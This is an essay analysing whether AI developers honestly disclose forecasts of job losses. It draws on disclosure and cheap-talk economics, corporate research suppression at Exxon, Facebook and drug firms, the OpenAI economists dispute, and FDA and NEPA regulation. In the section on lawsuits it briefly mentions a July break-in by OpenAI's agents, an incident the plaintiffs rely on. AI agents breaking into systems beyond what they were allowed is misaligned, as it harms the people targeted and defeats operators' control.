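Usage data fit the first case fairly well because everyone knows developers have them. When Google publishes a reassuring study of white-collar work but keeps the task-level data, readers can reasonably ask why, although privacy and trade secrets are possible answers. Internal forecasts of job losses fit Dye's case because nobody outside a company knows whether it has one. A company that dislikes what its economists found can therefore act as though they never made a forecast.

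People may also be too trusting when a company stays silent. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a game in which one player held information and chose whether to reveal it. Those players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough when they were told nothing, unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. The public gets little such feedback about AI companies because it rarely learns what a silent company knew.

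The theory is also hard to apply to AI because people can infer bad news from a company's silence only if they know what the company would want to hide. A developer that publishes nothing about jobs may be hiding layoffs from officials, or it may be hiding from investors how little its customers have managed to automate.

### How much a biased forecast can convey

Although a developer can document what customers did last month, it cannot prove that it really expects three million job losses by 2030. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this kind of advice, which economists call cheap talk. The adviser knows the truth, wants the listener to believe something slightly different, and can say anything without penalty.

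Let the severity of the coming disruption run from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible), with every value equally likely. The developer knows the true value, and the public forms its best estimate from what the developer says. A bias of 1/20 means the developer wants this estimate to be 0.05 above the true value.

Even this small bias keeps exact numbers from being credible. If the public believed them, the developer would add 0.05 to each one. The public would learn to subtract 0.05, and the developer would then add more. A few broad categories can still be credible if moving up a category would raise the public's estimate by more than the developer wants.

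With a bias of 1/20, there can be at most three such categories, which could be called "small" (0 to 0.13), "moderate" (0.13 to 0.47) and "large" (0.47 to 1). On hearing a word, the public assumes the middle of its range, which is about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A developer that knows the severity is 0.20 would like the public to believe 0.25. The closest of the three estimates is 0.30, so the developer does best by truthfully saying "moderate".

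The boundaries come from the point at which a developer does not care which of two neighbouring words it uses:

boundary + bias = (estimate below + estimate above) ÷ 2.

At the upper boundary, 0.467 + 0.05 is 0.517, which is halfway between 0.30 and 0.733. The rule makes each category longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.2 here. Three categories therefore have lengths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, which add up to 1. Four categories would need lengths of at least 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1, so a fourth word is impossible.

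When a developer tends to exaggerate job losses, its forecasts of small losses are more informative than its forecasts of large ones. If 1 stands for ten million lost jobs, "small" covers only the range up to 1.3 million, while "large" could mean anything from 4.7 million to ten million. A developer that announced "9.2 million" would convey no more than one that said "large", because a developer that expected five million could just as easily have announced the same figure.

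If the developer instead wants to understate the harm, the categories are reversed. "Large" covers only severities above 0.87, and "small" covers everything up to 0.53. McCrory's statement that unemployment has not risen because of AI is most informative to people who suspect Anthropic of hyping its technology. Amodei's warning is more informative to people who think the company wants to placate Washington. Someone who does not know which way the company is biased cannot tell how much weight to give either statement.

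The next table shows the most a developer could convey at different levels of bias, using formulas from Jain and Roy's *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026). The last column shows how much the average squared error of the public's estimate falls, compared with hearing nothing.

| Bias toward exaggeration | Most messages people can tell apart | Severity at which "large" begins | Reduction in error |
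|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1, so words carry no information | – | 0% |

In the model, a slightly biased developer is still well worth listening to, because a forecast limited to three vague words removes four fifths of the error. At a bias of 0.20, the developer calls nine tenths of all possible outcomes "large", and at 0.25 nobody learns anything from its forecasts. No one has measured the bias of a real developer, so we don't know which of these cases applies.

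These are also upper limits. Jain and Roy note that it is always possible for nobody to learn anything from the exchange. If the public ignores every statement, the developer has no reason to choose its words carefully, so the public has good reason to keep ignoring them. Some of the senators who complained about AI executives this autumn seem close to ignoring every statement.

The model covers a single conversation without consequences, but developers have reputations to protect. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analysed what happens when speakers face a penalty for exaggerating. They still inflate their claims, but listeners allow for it and are not systematically misled. A dated forecast with a probability exposes a developer to such a penalty, because people can later compare it with events. Developers can avoid the penalty almost entirely by using vague words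 such as "could" and "large".

Speaking in public can also reduce the bias. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a second audience may make a speaker more or less credible. Suppose a developer wants investors to overestimate severity by 0.25 and officials to underestimate it by 0.15. It could convey nothing to investors alone and two messages to officials alone. If it has to tell both the same thing and cares about them equally, its biases partly cancel, leaving a bias of 0.05, and it can convey three messages.

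This is an argument for publishing forecasts rather than sending them to a ministry in confidence, but it applies only to claims that nobody can check. *Lobbying with two audiences* found that when a speaker can prove its claims, publicity no longer has this benefit and can have the opposite effect, with the speaker revealing everything to each audience in private but not in public. A developer might, for instance, show a labour ministry detailed records of automation by customer but withhold them from investors and unions.

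### What other industries did with their own research

Exxon is the best-documented case of a company that forecast a harm accurately and told the public something else. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the temperature projections that the oil company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with later measurements. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections proved accurate. On average, the projections implied warming of 0.20°C per decade, close to the measured rate. They were at least as good as those of independent academic and government scientists.

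Exxon's executives and advertisements meanwhile emphasised doubt. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that the earth was cooler than 20 years before. In 2000 the merged company, ExxonMobil, ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". ExxonMobil disputes that it misled the public, and its scientists did publish many of their findings in journals. But few voters read climate journals, and the company put far more effort into reaching them with its message of doubt.

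The comparison with AI has limits. Temperature is much easier to predict from physics than employment is from software, so no developer is likely to have job forecasts as good as Exxon's climate projections. Exxon's executives also reassured the public even though its research was alarming, whereas Amodei and Altman have both issued warnings about jobs that were gloomier than anything their economists found. The comparison is still relevant because Exxon made inaccurate public statements despite having accurate internal projections.

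Facebook's research on teenagers became public because an employee, Frances Haugen, copied it. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published findings from slides that staff had shared internally. Among teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies, 32 percent said Instagram made them feel worse. Six months earlier, when members of Congress asked Mark Zuckerberg about children's mental health, he had cited research on the benefits of using social apps to connect with people.

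The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on most of the issues in the survey, more teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt. This fairly corrected some headlines. The survey recorded what girls believed about Instagram's effects, which is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. Even so, the company had not volunteered the finding, and parents had not known of it.

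Another episode from 2021 was a clearer case of a company choosing what to publish. That August, Facebook released a report on the most widely viewed posts in the United States from April to June. The New York Times then revealed that Facebook had prepared a similar report for January to March and shelved it. The most viewed link in the shelved report was a news story suggesting that a coronavirus vaccine might have killed a doctor. Facebook released that report after the Times article appeared. Someone who had read only the April to June report would have found nothing false in it, and so no sign that an earlier one had been withheld.

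After the leaks, Zuckerberg wrote that attacking companies for studying their effects sends the message that "it's safer not to look at all". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Dye's model supports him, since a company that has done no research has no findings to hide. Two years later, dozens of US states sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and relied partly on its internal research.

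Drug trials provide better statistics, because thousands of companies and universities have tested medicines in comparable ways. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared studies with and without industry funding. Sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27 percent more often, so if 50 of 100 independent studies reported such results, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reported favourable conclusions 34 percent more often.

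The sponsored studies were no worse on most standard checks of method, and they were better at concealing from participants which treatment they had received. The difference must come from something those checks don't cover. Sponsors can compare a new drug with a weak alternative, leave disappointing trials unpublished, or describe mediocre results generously. Some of the gap could have an innocent explanation, if companies pay for trials mainly when a drug already looks promising.

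Developers have similar choices when they study their own products' effects. Google's omission of paid API traffic, for example, made its results look milder, though the company disclosed the omission and may have had privacy reasons for it. Nobody has compared developer-funded with independent studies of AI and jobs, as Lundh and colleagues did for medicine. There are still too few such studies, and many of the independent ones use developers' data.

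### The dispute over OpenAI's economists

OpenAI has already been accused of suppressing research. In December 2025 WIRED reported that the company had become reluctant to publish work on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two members of its economics team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September. In an internal farewell message, he described a tension between rigorous research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. He later helped organise the economists' statement of July 2026.

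OpenAI replied that the team did rigorous work on how people use AI, covering possible disruption as well as benefits. In a message to staff after Cunningham left, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that OpenAI should discuss difficult subjects but also build solutions, because it was putting the technology into the world. This is a respectable view of what a company should do, but it also gives managers a reason to hold back a worrying finding until they have a solution.

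Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, made an earlier complaint when he left in October 2024. He said it had become hard to publish on all the topics he cared about, though he accepted that companies need some limits. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI broke up his team and moved its economic researchers under a new chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji.

WIRED relied largely on anonymous sources, and outsiders have not seen the research that OpenAI supposedly held back. The company's published work is easier to judge. In October 2025, a month after Cunningham left, its researchers described chatbots as supporting workers instead of replacing them, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025).

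OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* (April 2026) goes beyond exposure scores by combining what AI can do with whether a job still needs a human, whether lower costs would increase demand, and how much people already use AI for the work. According to Morningstar, the study put 18 percent of US jobs at "relatively higher risk" of disappearing soon, but found reorganisation or growth more likely than outright losses even among those. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reported that in the occupations at highest risk, AI could in theory do 90 percent of the tasks, while workers used it for less than a quarter of that.

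OpenAI still writes about jobs at risk, but the emphasis is consistently calming. Morningstar presented the result as "just 18%" of jobs, which is nearly 30 million people. On 30 June, Chatterji said that jobs data contradict the fear of AI unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears*.

None of this proves that WIRED was right. With unemployment at about 4 percent, an independent economist could easily have reached the same conclusions, and many have. OpenAI has also continued to release data on work, including figures that outsiders can analyse. But readers can't tell from the published papers whether OpenAI withheld others. Settling the dispute would require a list of the studies OpenAI's economists began and what happened to each one.

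### Publications that do not fit the pattern

Anthropic has published work that a company trying only to impress or only to reassure would probably have withheld. Its September 2026 scenarios included one in which nearly a fifth of cognitive workers were unemployed, which is unlikely to reassure voters. Its economists also found no clear rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. That finding is awkward for the company because its chief executive had predicted such a rise and its value depends on how much work its models can do.

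Neither publication hurt Anthropic much, however. The scenarios did not include probabilities, and Jack Clark, a co-founder, gave none when he discussed them in NPR's *A new Anthropic model*. He expected the technology to improve very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly, and said policymakers "should get ready to spend". The finding on unemployment disappoints investors who hoped for rapid automation but pleases officials who fear it.

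A better test is whether a company publishes evidence of a specific, recent harm connected with its own product. The closest example is Massenkoff and McCrory's finding of slower hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI. Their measure relied partly on Claude's usage data, so Anthropic drew attention to a possible effect of its own product. The result was tentative, and the company could have left it out without anyone knowing.

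Releasing data is also evidence of good faith, because the developer cannot control what others conclude from it. When Anthropic released the usage data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used, it could not have known how unflattering their findings on young workers would be.

Commercial incentives may distort official statements more than private beliefs. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median forecasts of AI company and policy staff resembled those of economists. These staff were not speaking for their employers and had little to gain from hype or reassurance, so their answers are a useful check on executives' statements, though most of the staff probably had no access to unpublished economic research.

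### The price of candour

In a prospectus filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti noted. Seventeen days later, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

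The opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mostly quote the companies themselves. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI will go "really, really badly", Elon Musk on "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also cite Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime.

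The plaintiffs wrote of the companies' predictions that "Defendants are not wrong." They also used Anthropic's prospectus as evidence that the company knows its products are dangerous. In an amended version filed two days before the suit, Anthropic had warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law encourages companies to tell shareholders about such dangers.

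US courts generally allow a company's own statements as evidence against it. A warning can help show that the company knew of a danger, but it does not show that the company broke the law, and no court has yet decided whether these claims have merit. The plaintiffs also rely on real incidents, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, so they could have sued even if every executive had kept quiet. They also sued Meta, even though the remark they quote from Zuckerberg, that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", is mild by comparison.

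Acting on a warning carries its own legal risks. In September, Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit that accused the four developers of coordinating to slow AI down, at the expense of paying subscribers. For part of that autumn, the same developers also faced other plaintiffs who wanted a court to stop their AI work.

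A forecast of job losses would probably carry less legal risk than a forecast of extinction or cyberattack. Replacing workers with software is usually legal, and a displaced bookkeeper has no obvious claim against the software's developer. But the nonprofits sued under a California law against unfair business practices, which is broad enough that other plaintiffs might use it to sue over job losses, and lawsuits are expensive even for companies that win. Opponents could also quote a forecast such as "our product will eliminate 40,000 bookkeeping jobs next year" in court, in Congress and in campaign advertisements. The developer's lawyers would therefore have good reason to recommend "could affect some occupations" instead.

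## How drug labelling makes manufacturers warn

Drug companies also lose sales when people learn what harm their products can do, but US law makes them disclose it on the label. Congress built this system in stages, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). A 1906 law banned the sale of misbranded drugs. From 1938 a manufacturer had to send its test reports and proposed label to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. Until 1962 the FDA had to prove harm to keep a drug off the market. Congress then made manufacturers prove that their drugs were safe and effective.

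| Step | Who writes | Who checks | What a lie or omission can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | The company or university that runs the trial | Journals, and anyone who compares the entry with the published results | Many major journals refuse trials that nobody registered in advance |
| Application to sell | The company | The FDA, using the trial records | Refusal or delay; knowingly deceiving a federal agency is also a crime |
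| Label, including any boxed warning | The company drafts it | The FDA, which approves the exact wording | Selling a drug without adequate warnings is illegal |
| Reports of harm after sale | The company, partly from what doctors tell it | The FDA, with limited staff | The FDA can order a new label or take the drug off the market |
| Lawsuit | The injured patient | A judge and jury | Damages |

### Trials and the data behind them

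Before a trial starts, the people running it register it on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database that Congress created in 1997. The entry summarizes the trial's plan, or protocol, including who can take part and which results the researchers will measure. It also names the primary outcome, the result they will use to judge whether the drug worked.

Researchers have to name the primary outcome in advance because a trial measures many things, and some can look good by chance. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing beneficial on any one outcome. If a trial of that drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent. Researchers who choose their primary outcome afterwards can pick one that looked good and present it as the finding.

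Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8 percent) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

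This does not prove that registration caused the fall. Registration and the year 2000 coincide exactly in the sample, so anything else that changed around then could be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out the possibility that later trials more often compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because the share using placebos barely changed. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to add anything, and the Institute had become more involved in running the trials. The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome, so about half might have reported success if they had been free to choose their outcome.

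Kaplan and Irvin also caution that their result may not apply to trials that companies sponsor. Sponsored trials still differ from others even when they are registered. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases be Improved?* examined 83 registered heart trials with published results. Of those with industry funding, 55 percent met their main goal, compared with 25 percent of the others. One reason may be that companies can register an easy question, such as whether a drug is no worse than an existing one. Many researchers also register a trial but never post the results. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that only 36 percent of trials from 2007, when the registry began to publish results, had posted any, up from earlier years.

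A further safeguard is that the FDA does not have to rely on what companies publish. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?* that the agency follows trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail. The case of antidepressants for children shows why this access matters and how the system can fail.

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, journals published several trials that presented newer antidepressants as safe and effective for depressed young people, and doctors increasingly prescribed them. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) recount in *Duty to Warn* that many other trials went unpublished, probably because the drugs had not worked. The unpublished records also contained signs that the drugs made some patients suicidal. In 2003 the British regulator advised against giving one of the drugs, paroxetine, to under-18s, and the FDA commissioned experts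 at Columbia University to re-examine the reports of harm.

Researchers had classified suicidal events inconsistently across the trials, so the experts reclassified all the events under one set of definitions, without knowing who had taken a drug and who a placebo. Across 23 trials, the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.71 times as high on the drugs as on placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. With access to the records, the FDA found a danger that journal readers could not see, but only after doctors had been prescribing the drugs to children for years.

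The choice of measure also affected whether a risk showed up. When GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of paroxetine, reviewed reports of harm from its own trials in young people, it found suicide-related events in 3.4 percent of those on the drug and 0.9 percent of those on a placebo. Answers to the suicide questions on the trials' depression questionnaires showed no difference between the groups. An AI developer could likewise find no effect in unemployment figures and miss a fall in hiring.

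Researchers can also obscure a clear result by reanalysing it. In a large government-funded trial, 10 of 109 adolescents taking fluoxetine alone had a suicidal event in the first 12 weeks, against 3 of 112 on a placebo. A later paper by the same team, covering 36 weeks, reported 16 and 12, and the difference was no longer significant. But nine of the 12 placebo patients who had events had already started taking an antidepressant when the event occurred. Spielmans and colleagues could detect this because the paper gave enough detail for outsiders to redo the count.

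### From the label to the courtroom

The company drafts the label, and the FDA can ask for changes before approving it. This can take years. In 1981 the drug company Wyeth applied to revise the label of Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug that causes gangrene if it enters an artery. The FDA suggested a different warning about this danger in 1987, and Wyeth sent back a version in 1988. The FDA did not reply until 1996, when it told Wyeth to keep the existing wording. It approved the application in 1998.

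The FDA requires a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, for the most serious risks. It ordered one for antidepressants in October 2004. According to *Suicide in pediatrics*, the warning recommended that doctors ideally see young patients every week for the first four weeks of treatment, every other week for the next four, and again at 12 weeks.

After a drug goes on sale, the company must keep watching for harm and report it, and it often promises the FDA further studies. Companies are much less diligent at this stage. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments (31 percent) five years later.

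A drug company must add a warning as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of an association" between its drug and a serious hazard, even if the drug has not been proven to be the cause. The company can strengthen a warning at once and seek FDA approval afterwards. Since 2007 the FDA has also been able to order a change.

Wyeth's failure to strengthen its warning for Phenergan led to the Supreme Court case. In April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic in Vermont with a migraine. A physician assistant tried to inject Phenergan directly into a vein, but the drug reached an artery, and doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm. A drip would have almost eliminated the risk. The label mentioned gangrene and amputation but had no specific warning about direct injection, although Levine presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations, the first of which Wyeth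 had learned about in 1967.

A jury awarded her $7.4 million, which the court reduced because the clinic had already settled with her. Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved the label. The U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that FDA approval was not a complete defence, because the manufacturer is responsible for its label as long as the drug is on the market. The majority noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that manufacturers know more about their own products than the FDA does, especially after the products go on sale. It added that lawsuits uncover unknown dangers and give companies a reason to disclose them promptly.

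Liability also has drawbacks. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the majority, noted the argument that it can raise prices so high that some sick people cannot get the drugs they need. It can also punish a company for other people's mistakes. The jury held Wyeth responsible despite evidence that the assistant had given Levine more than the recommended dose and had continued after she complained of pain. Companies that fear such verdicts may prefer to warn of every possible risk.

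### What the antidepressant warning did

Too many warnings, or overly strong ones, can keep people from a treatment they need. Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, looked for this effect in young people. Of the 34 studies they found, 11 met their standards for avoiding bias. The FDA had wanted doctors to monitor patients more closely, but the only study that measured this found no evidence that monitoring increased. Several studies found that young people received less mental health care after the warnings. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which Soumerai and colleagues treat as a sign of suicide attempts, then rose markedly, and so did suicides.

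Spielmans and colleagues had already criticized the case against the warning. A much-cited 2007 study by Robert Gibbons and others blamed the warning for a rise in youth suicides between 2003 and 2004, but the FDA did not order it until October 2004, and the suicide rate stayed almost the same in 2005. Another study, led by Christine Lu, who later worked on the 2024 review, linked reduced prescribing to more poisonings. Spielmans and colleagues objected that prescribing had changed by less than one percentage point, and that poisoning with psychiatric drugs is a poor measure of suicide attempts. The objection about poisonings also applies to part of the 2024 review, but their paper was published four years earlier and does not address the rest.

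Specialists still disagree about antidepressants and suicide risk. Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, conclude that the drugs protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicides among the young. They add that the US health secretary wrongly told Congress that the boxed warning covers homicidal behaviour, so even a short official text can be misreported. In the same month, October 2026, the British regulator announced in *Antidepressants* (MHRA, 2026) that it was strengthening its communication with patients of all ages about the risk of suicidal thoughts.

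The evidence about the drugs' effects is much better than the evidence about the warning's. Researchers gave the drugs to some patients and placebos to others, but the whole country received the warning at once, so nobody can observe what would have happened without it. It seems fairly clear that treatment fell after the warning and that the extra monitoring did not happen. Whether the warning led to more suicides is much less certain. Public forecasts of job losses also reach everyone at once, which makes their effects hard to measure too.

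### Hormone therapy and the cost of overwarning

The FDA concluded that it had overwarned women about hormone therapy, which relieves hot flashes and other symptoms of menopause. The boxed warnings dated from 2003, after a large trial, the Women's Health Initiative, raised concern about breast cancer. The average participant was 63, according to Manatt's *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy* (2025), while most women reach menopause around 50. The risk may be much smaller for a woman who starts treatment at 51 than for one in her sixties.

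On 10 November 2025 the federal health department announced that the FDA would remove boxed warnings from more than 20 pills, patches and creams used as hormone therapy for menopause, calling the warnings misleading (HHS, 2025). The FDA would remove warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and probable dementia, but keep one about endometrial cancer on products that contain only estrogen (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapy for menopause*). It has since approved new labels for six products.

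Officials said use of the therapy "plummeted" after the warnings appeared. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said that tens of millions of women had gone without its benefits because of "a distortion of risk", as Medical Economics (2025) reported. His number is hard to assess because the trial was front-page news in 2002, before the labels changed, so many women would have stopped treatment anyway. Perrone (2025) reported in *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* that the FDA had convened an expert panel and invited public comments before it removed the warning, but that some doctors thought the process was flawed.

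There is also evidence that the alarm did good. Kaplan and Irvin classed the Initiative's trial of combined hormones as showing harm on its main outcome, coronary heart disease. They also cite an economic model's estimate that publishing the research spared many women breast cancer or heart disease and returned about $140 for every dollar spent on the trial.

The warning may have protected older women but frightened younger women away from a treatment that would have helped them, in which case both accounts are partly right. If so, the mistake was to give everyone the same warning, and it took 22 years to correct. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by announcing that "office jobs" are at risk when its evidence concerns junior programmers. A warning would do less harm if it named the group, gave the size of the risk and set a date for its own review.

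### Where the comparison with AI fails

Several people have proposed regulating AI as the FDA regulates drugs. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor who often criticises the AI industry, told Congress in 2023 that he wanted an FDA-like regime to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. Libertarian writers, including Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, quickly opposed the idea, according to Carpenter and Ezell. Most of this debate is about safety, and the comparison with drugs is weaker for AI's effects on jobs.

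A drug label works partly because the patient, or a doctor who is supposed to act in her interest, can read it and decide against the drug. When AI is sold for use at work, the employer decides whether to buy it, and a warning about job losses may even attract employers who want to save on wages. Such a warning would have to reach people who can act on it in other ways, such as workers choosing what to study and officials planning unemployment benefits.

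Drug companies can also compare patients who take a drug with patients who do not. A developer could try the same with employers, but the results might mislead because firms can take customers from each other, whereas one patient's recovery does not usually make another patient ill. Suppose the developer gives an AI tool to 500 randomly chosen accounting firms and withholds it from 500 others, and each group starts with 10,000 employees. The firms with the tool win customers from the rest and grow to 10,200 employees, while the others shrink to 9,400. The firms with AI would then have 800 more employees than the firms without it, although the two groups together had lost 400 jobs.

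A drug's chemical composition also stays the same after approval, whereas developers retrain and update AI models. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) makes this point about medical AI, but adds that researchers can still measure a changing system's effects. Carpenter and Ezell point out that customers can also modify a model or build other software around it, so a regulator may not know when it is dealing with a new product. Regulators also know roughly which harms to look for in a drug, such as liver damage, and have established ways to estimate how likely those harms are. With AI, people may not be able to list all the possible harms, let alone estimate their probabilities.

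The FDA's greatest power is that it can refuse to approve a drug. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies learned how drugs work because they needed the evidence to enter the market, while large technology companies treat fines as a routine expense. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they always have another application ahead and a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

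The US government has moved toward approving AI models before release, though mainly for security reasons. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, suggested releasing future models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The order President Trump signed in June made the vetting voluntary and limited it to 30 days and to national security risks (O'Brien, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026). In July the Cato Institute complained that the White House might have created an FDA for AI in practice, with standards that nobody outside could identify. A Senate draft would go further and give the government formal power to refuse a model's release (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

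Extending this kind of pre-approval to job losses would be a mistake. The FDA mostly weighs benefits and harms to the same patients, but a model that makes accounting cheaper helps customers and hurts accountants, and no trial can determine how much one group should lose for the other's gain. The usual objections to pre-approval also apply. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a leading model could slow progress across the whole economy, and that pre-approval favours large companies.

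Disclosure rules lose much of their force when companies don't need approval before they sell. The 1906 drug law required honest labels but not approval. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, which cites that law as a precedent, recounts that federal chemists tested Clark Stanley's "snake oil" in 1916 and found that it was mostly mineral oil. Stanley paid a $20 fine. A disclosure duty on AI developers would need a penalty larger than what they would lose by disclosing honestly.

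### What could carry over

Three parts of the drug system do not depend on a regulator's power to refuse the product. Developers could register their studies of how their products affect jobs before starting them, naming the main outcome they will measure and the date by which they will publish. Outsiders would then have the list of studies they lack in the dispute over OpenAI's economists, and developers would find it harder to drop an unwelcome result quietly. The heart trials suggest that developers could still choose easy questions, so someone outside the company should be able to propose questions too.

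A public agency could also have access to the records behind those studies. The antidepressant case suggests that access is not enough if each company classifies events in its own way. AI developers already differ in how they match conversations to occupations and what they count as automation. With the underlying data, the agency could apply the same definitions to every company, as the Columbia experts did, and check whether a reassuring result still held.

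Reporting after release may be the most useful part of drug regulation to copy, because no trial before release could capture AI's gradual effects on work. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a US government advisory body, has called for a system for reporting harm from AI, with the FDA's system as a reference point. The threshold for reporting effects on jobs should be closer to the drug rule's "reasonable evidence" than to proof of cause. Anthropic's tentative finding of slower hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI would probably meet that standard. A low threshold will produce some false alarms, so developers would need to correct or withdraw reports as evidence improved. They would also need deadlines, with penalties for missing them, since drug companies left more than two thirds of their promised studies unfinished after five years.

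## How environmental impact statements require prediction before a project

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires US federal agencies to publish their estimate of a major project's effects before they let it go ahead. The law relies on prediction because nobody can build a dam on trial, whereas a drug company can test a medicine on volunteers before selling it. A dam's effects, like an AI model's effects on jobs, depend partly on people the builder does not control, and agencies have been forecasting such projects' effects for more than fifty years.

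### From proposal to decision

The duty falls on the federal government even when a private company runs the project. It arises when an agency proposes a "major federal action", such as building a road, paying for one, or giving a company a permit. The agency can skip the analysis for routine actions that normally have no significant effect. If it expects no significant effect from a particular project, or doesn't know whether there will be one, it writes a short environmental assessment. It must write a full environmental impact statement only when it can reasonably foresee a significant effect. Fewer than 1 percent of reviews led to a full statement, according to an official estimate that the Government Accountability Office published in 2014.

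*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, a U.S. Supreme Court case about a proposed ski resort in Washington State, shows how an agency prepares a full statement. A company wanted to build the resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest, and needed a permit from the U.S. Forest Service. In such cases, an agency first announces that it is preparing a statement and asks what it should study, a stage called scoping. It then drafts the statement, which must compare the proposal with feasible alternatives, including doing nothing. The Forest Service compared resorts of several sizes with no resort, and estimated the effects on air quality and 75 species of wildlife. It expected 31 species to decline within ten years and 24 to increase, and the pine marten and the nesting goshawk to disappear from the area.

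Other agencies and the public then commented on the draft. Washington's Department of Game objected to the Forest Service's forecast that the herd of mule deer that wintered in the valley might shrink by 15 percent. The department thought the herd could shrink by more than half. Hunters had killed 3,247 deer in the area in 1981 and spent about $1,980 for each one, or more than $6 million in total. The department estimated that if the number of deer killed fell in proportion to the herd, Washington businesses would lose over $3 million a year.

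An agency has to address serious opposing views in its final statement, and the Forest Service summarised the state's estimate alongside its own. In July 1984 it approved a resort with 16 lifts for 8,200 skiers, the second-largest option, and told its staff to arrange measures to protect the air and the deer. Opponents can challenge such a decision in court, and four groups did. Judges in these cases decide whether the agency followed the procedure and considered the evidence reasonably, not whose forecast is right.

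Companies have long supplied data and draft text for environmental impact statements. Since Congress amended NEPA in 2023, agencies have had to let a project's sponsor prepare the whole statement under supervision, but the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* still requires the agency to evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for it. A similar rule for AI would let a developer draft a forecast from its own records but make a public agency responsible for it. That would make developers' forecasts about their own products somewhat more credible, provided the agency had enough expertise to notice what the developer had left out.

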